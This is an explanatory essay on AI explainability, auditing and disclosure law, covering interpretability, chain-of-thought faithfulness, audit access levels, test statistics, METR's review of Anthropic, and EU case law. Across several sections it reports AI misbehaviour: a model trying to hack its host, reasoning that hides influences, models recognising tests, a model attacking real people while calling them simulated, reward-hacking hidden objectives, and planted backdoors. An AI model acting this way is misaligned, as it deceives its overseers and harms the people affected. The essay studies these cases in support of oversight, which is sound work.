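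Even an accurate label may not show what a feature does in the model. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a blogger's overview of the field, describes an Anthropic investigation into why its Mythos model sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on. The researchers found active features for security risks and unsafe code. Suppressing these features made the model more aggressive, apparently because they had been part of the reasoning that held it back.

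The more ambitious hope is to read a whole network like a computer program. The connections between features are the same for every input, which makes them seem the obvious place to start. But some large connections join features that are never active together in practice, so they suggest a function that the network doesn't have. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study these misleading connections in a single-layer network in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*.

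Two of the best-known interpretability teams have turned away from trying to explain models fully. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a strategic pivot at Google DeepMind from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which the team could make measurable progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team's main goal had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these work together. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now gives more weight to work that could help with safety within 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved in a particular incident.

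Cammarata is more optimistic and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and that individual neurons are mostly understandable. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of the units examined had one main job and only 2–4% remained unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata offers the essay as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Even if the percentages hold up, a list of what each neuron responds to would not by itself explain why the network refused a particular loan.

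### Asking the model for its reasons

Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, seem to offer an explanation that is much easier to get. Many of them write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Anyone can read it, but it may not be an accurate record of how the model reached its answer.

To test this, researchers ask a model a question, then repeat it with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint has probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports results for 12 models. The hint influenced 10,276 responses, and the reasoning acknowledged it in 7,161 of them, or 69.7%. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. An earlier Anthropic study, summarised in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), found rates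 as low as 25% for some kinds of hint in models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

The exact rates depend on how another model judges whether a chain of thought acknowledges the hint. When the researchers changed the method of judging, one model's rate fell from 81.0% to 71.9% and another's rose from 89.9% to 97.6%. A chain of thought that mentions the hint may still be unfaithful in other ways. The test checks one influence that the researchers planted, and reveals little about influences nobody thought of. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* also cites a study of models' activations which found that models sometimes settle on an answer early and keep producing reasoning for show.

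These omissions could matter a great deal. Suppose the lender used a language model and the applicant's postcode influenced its decision. An explanation that mentioned only her missed payments would be easy to understand but would leave out the one fact that might have given her grounds for a complaint.

Newer models may be harder to check by reading their written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

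### Turning internal activity into text

A model's own words can leave things out, so one alternative is to translate its activations into English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this with two modified copies of the model being studied. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives a list of activations and writes a short description of them. The second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstructed activations are close to the originals.

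The versions for three Claude models scored about 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average and 1 is perfect recovery. When early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to a user writing in English, the descriptions showed the model treating the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data with translated prompts but untranslated answers. They could confirm the lead only because they had access to that data.

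However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training requires the descriptions to be true. Šekrst and Geld add that a description only has to identify the activations for the reconstructor to succeed, much as a shelf mark identifies a library book without describing its plot. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the tool to find cases where Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so, and they used other methods to show that some internal state differs between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state differs but doubt that this establishes a belief, since the state might just as well track how artificial the prompt looks.

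Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured how often the descriptions go wrong. They split each one into individual claims and had a language model check every claim against the text that the studied model had been reading. They also tested how much information the descriptions carried, by having a judge use a description alone to pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates. These are their results for the four versions that Anthropic released:

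| Model studied | Claims the text contradicted or did not support | Correct continuation picked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

A description can be both informative and unreliable. For example, one text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description offered three different names, all wrong. Readers of the description could still tell that the text was about somebody's stage name and real name, which is often enough to guess what comes next. When Lek and colleagues trained their own versions, unsupported claims and badly written passages became more common as reconstruction improved. A different training method reduced the problem, but even on Gemma-3-12B, where it worked best, 60.8% of claims lacked support.

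These percentages don't measure faithfulness directly. A model may infer that a user is a nurse although the text never mentions it, and a description that includes this inference would count as unsupported even though it was right about the model. A claim can also match the text perfectly but have nothing to do with the model's answer. The verbaliser might even be rewriting the nearby text without using the activations much. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests for this with models that hint at a secret word but never say it. If a description contains the word, the verbaliser can't have copied it from the text, though it might have guessed it from the hints.

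*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations by changing the input and seeing what happens, a method the lender could recognise. In one case, a language model misdescribed the range of a function in a computer program. One explanation was that the names "max" and "min" had misled it. If so, changing the names to "a" and "b" should make the mistake much more or less frequent. Karvonen and colleagues count such a prediction as true if the rate of the behaviour shifts by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it shifts by 15 or less.

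For now, it makes sense to treat the translations as leads. Anthropic's researchers read them for recurring themes rather than single claims, and look for independent confirmation. Lindsey says that the company already bases some of its monitoring on such tools, but that they are not reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

### When there is no explanation to give

In 2019, the European expert group addressed "black box" models, whose outputs can't always be explained. It suggested traceability, auditability and open communication about what the system can do as substitutes for an explanation, provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. How much of this is needed depends on the context and on how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be.

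These measures might reveal a wrong entry in the applicant's file or an unfair pattern of refusals, but they would not explain why she was refused. A counterfactual would come closer to explaining this, but the group's examples did not include one.

The provision also has a gap that affects the lender more than the applicant. It covers what to do when a model is a black box, but does not address whether the developer needed one. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin considers that the main question. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019), Rudin argues that a simplified explanation of a complex model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it. Rudin also rejects the idea that accuracy generally requires complexity, at least for data with a modest number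 of meaningful columns, such as credit histories. In one example, a few rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts.

The philosopher Alex John London takes nearly the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and medicine has a long record of convincing theories that led to useless or harmful treatments. London argues that when knowledge of causes is this uncertain, careful testing of whether something works can matter more than an explanation of how it works.

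A well-known medical case shows why both have a point. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. A readable one contained the rule that asthma lowers the risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated asthma patients so intensively that they survived more often than others. Sending them home because the model rated them low-risk could have killed some of them. A test on further records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because those records contained the same pattern. Doctors who could read the rule saw at once that something was wrong.

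London could point out that accuracy on old records was never the right test, and that a trial under real conditions would have caught the error. But the trial would have done so by exposing patients to the error. Lenders face a different difficulty, because a lender can learn how many of its refusals are mistakes only by approving some applicants whom the network would reject. It could do that for a small random sample, at some cost. If it won't, its claim to have tested the network's accuracy is much weaker than the claim for aspirin.

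Maya Krishnan, also a philosopher, argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want it for the sake of something else, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination. Krishnan thinks people who insist on it mistake one possible solution for the problem. The argument fits the question of young borrowers well, because comparing error rates reveals the unfairness more directly than studying the network's parameters would. Gyevnar and colleagues similarly argue that research on explainable AI treats transparency as an end in itself, whereas in law it is a means to aims such as accountability.

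Krishnan's approach works less well when nobody knows what to look for. An auditor who decides to compare age groups can measure age discrimination, but no one had thought to test what the pneumonia models had learned about asthma. A readable model gives subject experts a chance to notice errors that nobody was looking for.

The lender should therefore do more than say that neural networks are hard to explain and offer logs and audits instead. Its network predicts repayment only slightly better than a formula that anyone can check, so it should at least have to show what benefit the extra accuracy brings. A developer of large language models can't switch to a readable model, because nobody has built one with comparable abilities, so its users and critics depend much more heavily on the records it keeps and the tests it allows.

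## What must an auditor be able to see and test?

### From a claim to a report

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. The auditor checks whether the organisation's statements are accurate, whether it meets the relevant standards, or both.

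Suppose the lender with the neural network says it treats young applicants fairly. Nobody can check that without knowing what "fairly" means. With the old formula, the gap in refusal rates between good payers under 30 and older ones was six percentage points. The lender now claims that the network's gap is at most five points, so the auditor has a specific limit to test against.

The auditor must be able to choose test cases from all the lender's past loans, because a lender that picks the sample can pick a flattering one. The auditor must also be able to run those loans through the network and confirm that it is the same version that decides on real applications. For example, an auditor might draw 1,000 borrowers under 30 and 2,000 older ones, all of whom repaid in full, and find that the network would have refused 110 of the younger borrowers (11%) and 160 of the older ones (8%).

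The measured gap is three points, but with samples of this size the 95% margin of error is about 2.3 points either way, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 5.3 points. Because that range extends above five, the auditor should report that the evidence does not yet establish the lender's claim, not that the claim is false. Four times as many loans would halve the margin, and the same three-point gap would then be enough to support the claim.

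The report should give the result and the margin, the date, the version of the network, how the auditor chose the loans, and anything the lender refused to show. It should also state that the test covers only people who got a loan.

The lender chose the five-point limit itself. If a regulator allowed only two points, the lender's claim could be true and its network could still be unacceptable. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to verify a company's claims, to evaluate its systems against outside standards, and to be free to set their own measures.

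An auditor can also agree with a claim but find the evidence offered for it inadequate. METR (2026), a Californian nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, did so when it reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. In one section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field, and cited a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

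### The model, the data and the company

A flawless audit of the lender's network could still miss problems that matter to applicants, because it covers only how the network behaves and, with enough access, what happens inside it. An audit of the data and development would examine where the loan records came from and how the lender trained and tested the network. It might show that one branch recorded a payment as missed after two days and another after thirty. An audit of the company would examine how staff use the scores, who may change the cut-off, and what happens to complaints. It might show that a regional manager quietly raised the cut-off for a month. A test of the network on past loans could easily miss both problems.

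Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to draw conclusions about a whole organisation from one part of it. They want auditors of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, to collectively cover a developer's software, computing hardware and governance. They are concerned about misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or user data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Some of these risks can arise from a model the developer has never released, because staff may use it every day or somebody may steal it.

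Their proposal leaves out companies that only build products on someone else's model, but Brundage and colleagues say that an audit of such a company would be fully credible only if somebody had also audited the model. If the lender had built its scoring tool on a commercial language model, an auditor could test the tool thoroughly and would still have to take much about the model on trust.

### What each degree of access can show

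An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and look at the outputs, while white-box access also lets the auditor work with the model's parameters and activations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024), an early and influential paper, explains why this difference matters. It adds a third category, "outside-the-box" access, which covers the data, code, documents and internal test results around the model. Auditors may also get to read a model's chain of thought or talk to the staff who built it.

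| Access | What it can show | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | How often the model fails the auditor's tests, and how results differ between groups | Failures that the tests don't trigger, and the causes of those they do |
| Chain of thought | Possible reasons for a result, and signs that the model has recognised a test | Influences that the written reasoning leaves out |
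| Parameters and activations | Weaknesses that an ordinary query would be unlikely to hit, and abilities that training has only suppressed | Where the data came from and how people use the model |
| Training and deployment records | Causes in the data, and tests that the company ran but did not publish | Anything that nobody recorded |
| Staff interviews | What the records mean, and how people work in practice | Anything that staff don't know or won't say |

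White-box access lets an auditor search for failures instead of waiting for one to turn up. The auditor can use the model's parameters to calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, then adjust the input step by step towards a failure. The auditor can also retrain a copy of the model slightly. If a model that refuses to give instructions for a weapon starts giving them afterwards, its earlier training had suppressed the ability without removing it.

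Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a black-box audit can miss a deliberately planted backdoor. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train its loan model. A dishonest company could build in a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key turn a refusal into an approval by slightly altering an application. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an auditor who could only query the model could not feasibly find even one application on which the tampered model and an untampered one disagree. For certain simple kinds of model, even full white-box access would not expose the backdoor. The company could hide it in the random numbers used for training, so an auditor would have to check how the company generated them.

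That result concerns a determined cheat, whereas an experiment at Anthropic tested something closer to an ordinary investigation. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in the programs that score answers during training. For example, it had learned that these programs gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it did not belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data found the hidden objective, and the team with neither did not.

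Only one team worked with the weaker access, so the result could partly reflect that team's skill or luck. The experiment also doesn't separate the benefit of seeing inside the model from the benefit of reading its training data. The data may often be more useful. For example, when researchers investigated why Claude sometimes replied in Russian, they got a lead from the model's activations but needed the training data to confirm it.

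Auditors of leading AI models now sometimes see more than the public does. For METR's first report on frontier risks, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read their chains of thought and review unpublished evidence. The companies had a say in which of that evidence METR could make public. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts. An auditor with both versions can judge whether the redactions change the overall impression the report gives, even if readers can't.

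### What a run of clean tests proves

Most audits rely partly on testing, and simple arithmetic limits what tests can prove. Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice in an unknown share *p* of its uses. One test comes out clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests all come out clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An auditor who has seen no failures can ask how large *p* could be before such a run becomes implausible. Taking 5% as the limit of plausibility gives

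(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 0.1%, which would mean up to 1,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but these tests cannot show that. To lower the bound to one failure in a million, the auditor would need about three million tests without a failure. If one of the 3,000 tests had failed, the bound would have been about 0.16%.

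The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every failure. If the doctor or program grading the answers misses half of the dangerous ones, the bound doubles to 0.2%.

It is hard to make tests independent of one another. An auditor who writes 30 questions and rephrases each one a hundred times has 3,000 tests, but may learn little more from them than from the original 30.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the tests resemble real use. Suppose all 3,000 test questions were in English, but 1% of real questions are in Welsh and the model answers all of those with dangerous advice. The model would pass every test but fail 10,000 times in a million uses, ten times the supposed maximum. An attacker can also break the assumption on purpose. If one input in a billion triggers a backdoor, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who knows that input can trigger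 the backdoor every time.

### Models that recognise a test

Tests also stop resembling use if the system can detect that it is being tested. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because test scenarios are often artificially neat, unlike real tasks.

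The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models before their release. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model acts as its developers intend, for example whether it sabotages a task when it has the chance.

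In the worst case, that would make the bound far too low. If a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and it does so in 96% of tests, then only 120 of 3,000 tests without a failure would show how it behaves otherwise. The upper bound on its failure rate when it doesn't suspect a test would rise from 0.1% to about 2.5%, or 25,000 failures in a million uses. Even this assumes that those 120 tests were typical of real use.

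Evidence that a model considered the possibility of a test doesn't show that it believed it was being tested, or that such a belief changed its behaviour. Anthropic has tried to measure whether recognising a test affects behaviour. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of the company's behavioural audits, and a judge scored them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that internal readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic does not estimate how the awareness changed those choices or by how much. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell whether the model would act worse outside a test or only comment less on odd prompts.

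An auditor with white-box access could check this by suppressing the internal features associated with recognising a test, much as researchers suppressed the "Texas" feature in the experiment on state capitals, and then running the same tests again. If the model misbehaved more often, the original results would have been too favourable. The auditor would still have to make sure that the suppression had not disturbed something else.

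Models can also make the opposite mistake and take reality for a test. During a UK AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes everything as a simulation. Otherwise a developer could dismiss nearly any bad result by saying the model knew it was a test.

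UK AISI interviewed 25 experts about the four things an overseer can inspect: a model's activations, its chain of thought, its actions, and its messages to other AI systems. In May 2026, the institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* concluded that existing methods largely worked for the systems of the time but relied on properties that future systems might not have. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found many of those properties weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. An auditor who depends on reading a model's reasoning should therefore check with each new model whether this still works.

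### Assurance levels and the case for confidentiality

A reader who knows only that a company "passed an audit" cannot tell whether the auditor spent an afternoon using a chatbot or three months examining the company's records. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much confidence to place in an audit's findings.

Brundage and colleagues want all frontier AI to meet at least AAL-1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, and want the most advanced developers to aim for AAL-2 soon. At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole organisation. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Auditors take less for granted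 at each higher level, and at AAL-4 they could rule out significant deception by the company.

For the lender, AAL-1 might roughly mean testing the network on loan files the lender supplied. At AAL-2, the auditor would draw the files from the full archive, read the training records and question the staff. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to rule out that the lender had prepared a false archive or kept a second network for real customers, a level of scrutiny that few auditors in any industry routinely apply.

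Brundage and colleagues want auditors to get much of this access in confidence, with only their conclusions and a summary or redacted report made public. They give several reasons why publication can't replace confidential access. Criminals could use a detailed description of a model's safeguards to get around them, and developers already withhold details about chemical and biological threats for that reason. Companies also have legitimate trade secrets, which the law protects to some extent. Much of the material takes expertise to interpret. When a company decides what to publish, outsiders rarely learn a test's exact conditions or whether someone softened a bad result.

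These are good reasons to have auditors, but they don't justify all the secrecy that companies would like. It is usually safe to publish how many times testers defeated a safeguard, even though publishing their method would be dangerous. Brundage and colleagues themselves think companies could and should publish more than they do. Confidential access also leaves the public relying on an auditor whose evidence they can't see. Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, such as METR, so they know the work well but also have a stake in the idea.

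An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to please the company that pays. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many top-rated securities collapsed. Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, a waiting period before people move between auditing and the industry, and research into other ways of paying auditors. Disclosure would reveal a conflict of interest but not remove it.

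Deep access also creates security risks, because each additional person who can copy a model's parameters makes theft more likely. A company can reduce the risk by letting only a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on its premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Casper and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that auditors could also run white-box tests through a controlled interface without holding a copy of the model. This protects the parameters well, but the company controls the interface, so the auditor has to trust that it connects to the right model.

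Keeping part of an audit secret makes it harder to game. A developer who knows the exact test questions can train a model to do well on them without making it any safer. But if the criteria are also secret, outsiders can't object that they are too lax. Schools publish the syllabus but keep the exam paper secret, and something similar would work for the lender's audit. The auditor could publish the five-point limit and the calculation method but keep the choice of loans secret until the day of the test.

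Findings also become outdated. The lender may retrain its network every month, and a report on the March version is weak evidence about the June version. Brundage and colleagues warn that some conclusions about AI systems can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would thoroughly review slow-changing matters, such as a company's governance, at regular intervals, and would carry out another review after a new release or serious incident. Software would monitor the parts that change daily.

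### METR at Anthropic, August to November 2026

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 shows that a confidential assessment can be extensive even though little of it may reach the public. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If models help to build their successors, progress could become too fast for outside oversight, so Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration.

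Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version, which METR could read, gave a less certain estimate. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also found it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

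The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the number of staff interviews at about fifteen. The data included training metrics, benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, and Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected. METR worked from records and interviews, and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

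As part of the test, METR examined the trend in a single score that Anthropic calculates from its models' results on many benchmarks, using its own version of an index from the research group Epoch AI. The score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Unreleased models affected this result. METR learned when each one became available to most Anthropic employees, so it could place them on the same timeline as the public models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who saw only the public models could argue for a single jump with no lasting change in pace. The internal models make that interpretation much harder to defend, and black-box tests of Anthropic's products could not have supplied this evidence.

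However, the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is narrower than the real uncertainty because it reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. With other reasonable choices of method, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. This may be because earlier scores had understated Anthropic's models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

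Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. They also guessed that AI caused around 80% of the current acceleration. Staff had estimated in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated those answers as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a long training run, and the experiment may lead nowhere.

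The public received METR's conclusions without most of the supporting evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

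That reason has merit, because if rapid progress is the danger, publishing instructions for it could increase the risk. But the redactions also protect Anthropic from its competitors, and an outsider can't tell which were necessary for safety and which merely suited the company. METR had secured the right to say when Anthropic redacted something and whether important findings depended on the missing material. It published a table of what it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. This is much better than silent deletion, though METR admitted that the public had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

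The assessment itself was also incomplete. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Brundage and colleagues list the allocation of computing power among the things a frontier auditor may need to see. Because computing power is expensive and its use leaves records, its allocation is better evidence of a company's priorities than statements about safety, which cost nothing to make.

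METR's independence was good but not complete. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also disclosed that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access, so even an auditor who takes no money from a company can depend on it.

Despite these limits, the access affected what METR could conclude about Anthropic's public claims. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. A reader with only the August report would have little reason to suspect this. That reader still can't fully check METR's reasoning, and the published benchmark analysis on its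 own is consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling.

### Proofs about a model that nobody shows

For each piece of evidence, Anthropic could essentially either let METR publish it or redact it. Cryptographers have been working on a third option, the zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone show that a calculation on secret data gave a certain result without revealing the data.

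The lender could first publish a commitment to its network, a short string of characters calculated from all 50,000 parameters. Nobody can recover the parameters from the string, but the lender can't change one of them later without being caught. The auditor then chooses the past loans and asks for the difference in refusal rates between younger and older borrowers. The lender runs the calculation in private and returns the answer, three percentage points, with a proof that it came from the committed network and those loans. The auditor's software checks the proof and will almost certainly reject it if the lender has switched networks or changed the answer.

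The lender could attach a similar proof to each real decision. The refused applicant would then know that the network that assessed her was the one the auditor tested. An ordinary black-box audit can't guarantee this, because a dishonest lender could give the auditor one network and use another for its customers.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to training. The developer commits to both the training data and the finished model, and proves that training on that data produced that model. An auditor can then ask, for example, whether the data include a particular copyrighted work, and get a provably correct answer without seeing the rest. The paper demonstrates this on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems. The parameters and data stay secret, but the developer must reveal the model's general design.

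*FairProof* (Yadav, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) presents a system for the people affected by a model's decisions. It gives each applicant a certificate showing how much someone else could differ from them and still be certain to get the same decision, with a proof that the company calculated this correctly. The system works for a simple type of neural network, so it might suit a lender but not a chatbot developer.

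Proofs for large models take more computation because they have to cover every step of a very long calculation. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove that a language model with 13 billion parameters had processed one input correctly. At that speed, proving 3,000 tests one after another would take about a month. The leading models are far larger, although faster methods and hardware should shorten the time.

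Even a fast proof would only establish that someone did the calculation correctly. If a clerk entered two missed payments as three, the proof would still be valid, even though the calculation used the wrong number. The auditor also has to express the question as a calculation, which is easy for a gap in refusal rates but not for whether managers listen to their safety staff.

In METR's case, Anthropic could in principle have proved that its secret benchmark scores produced the published trend. That proof would have helped readers who doubted the calculation. It would have been less help in assessing the evidence behind METR's wider judgment, because METR reported that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

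## What does the law require developers to tell each audience?

METR could study Anthropic's records because Anthropic agreed. Most people who want information about an AI system can insist only on what the law entitles them to, which depends on whether they are customers, regulators or companies building on someone else's model.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. Her attempt to find out why led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), now the leading judgment on what companies must explain to the people they score.

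CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 15 gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision seriously affects them. Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK a score that, strangely, indicated very good credit. It had also told her that the score gave equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her.

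In October 2019 an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law. CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the judgment, but the city decided that the company had told her enough, even though it had given her no more information since the ruling. She went back to court, and the judges asked an expert what the company should hand over. The expert's list included the data on CK, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to each factor in her case, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this information, the expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

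The Vienna judges then consulted the EU court, which held instead that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. The Vienna court could, however, decide that a counterfactual explanation was sufficient. The EU court added that complex calculations don't excuse a company from its duty to explain.

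The court's ruling settled a long academic dispute. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017) that the regulation mentions an explanation of a particular decision only in its preamble, which is not binding. The court used the preamble to interpret Article 15 and concluded that the article includes a right to such an explanation.

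The phrase "actually applied" legally requires an explanation to be faithful to the system it describes. A simple formula fitted to a neural network's scores may not meet this requirement, because it only approximates the network. The court did not discuss such methods, but a lender that uses a neural network would be safer with counterfactuals, which come from the network itself.

The Vienna judges had also worried that a right to information would be worthless if companies could make the information up, a reasonable concern given CK's "very good" score. The EU court ruled that CK may see the profile the phone company actually relied on, and that Dun & Bradstreet must explain, in terms she can understand, why that profile differs from the result it gave her. The court did not give her the expert's list of other scores. If she still doubts the explanation, she has to rely on a court or on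 the data protection authority, which can demand whatever information it needs from the company to audit the explanation.

This right covers only decisions made *solely* by automated means. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the same court had ruled that a score can itself count as the decision if the agency's customer draws strongly on it. Otherwise both companies could deny responsibility, the scoring company because it hadn't made the decision and the phone company because it hadn't calculated the score.

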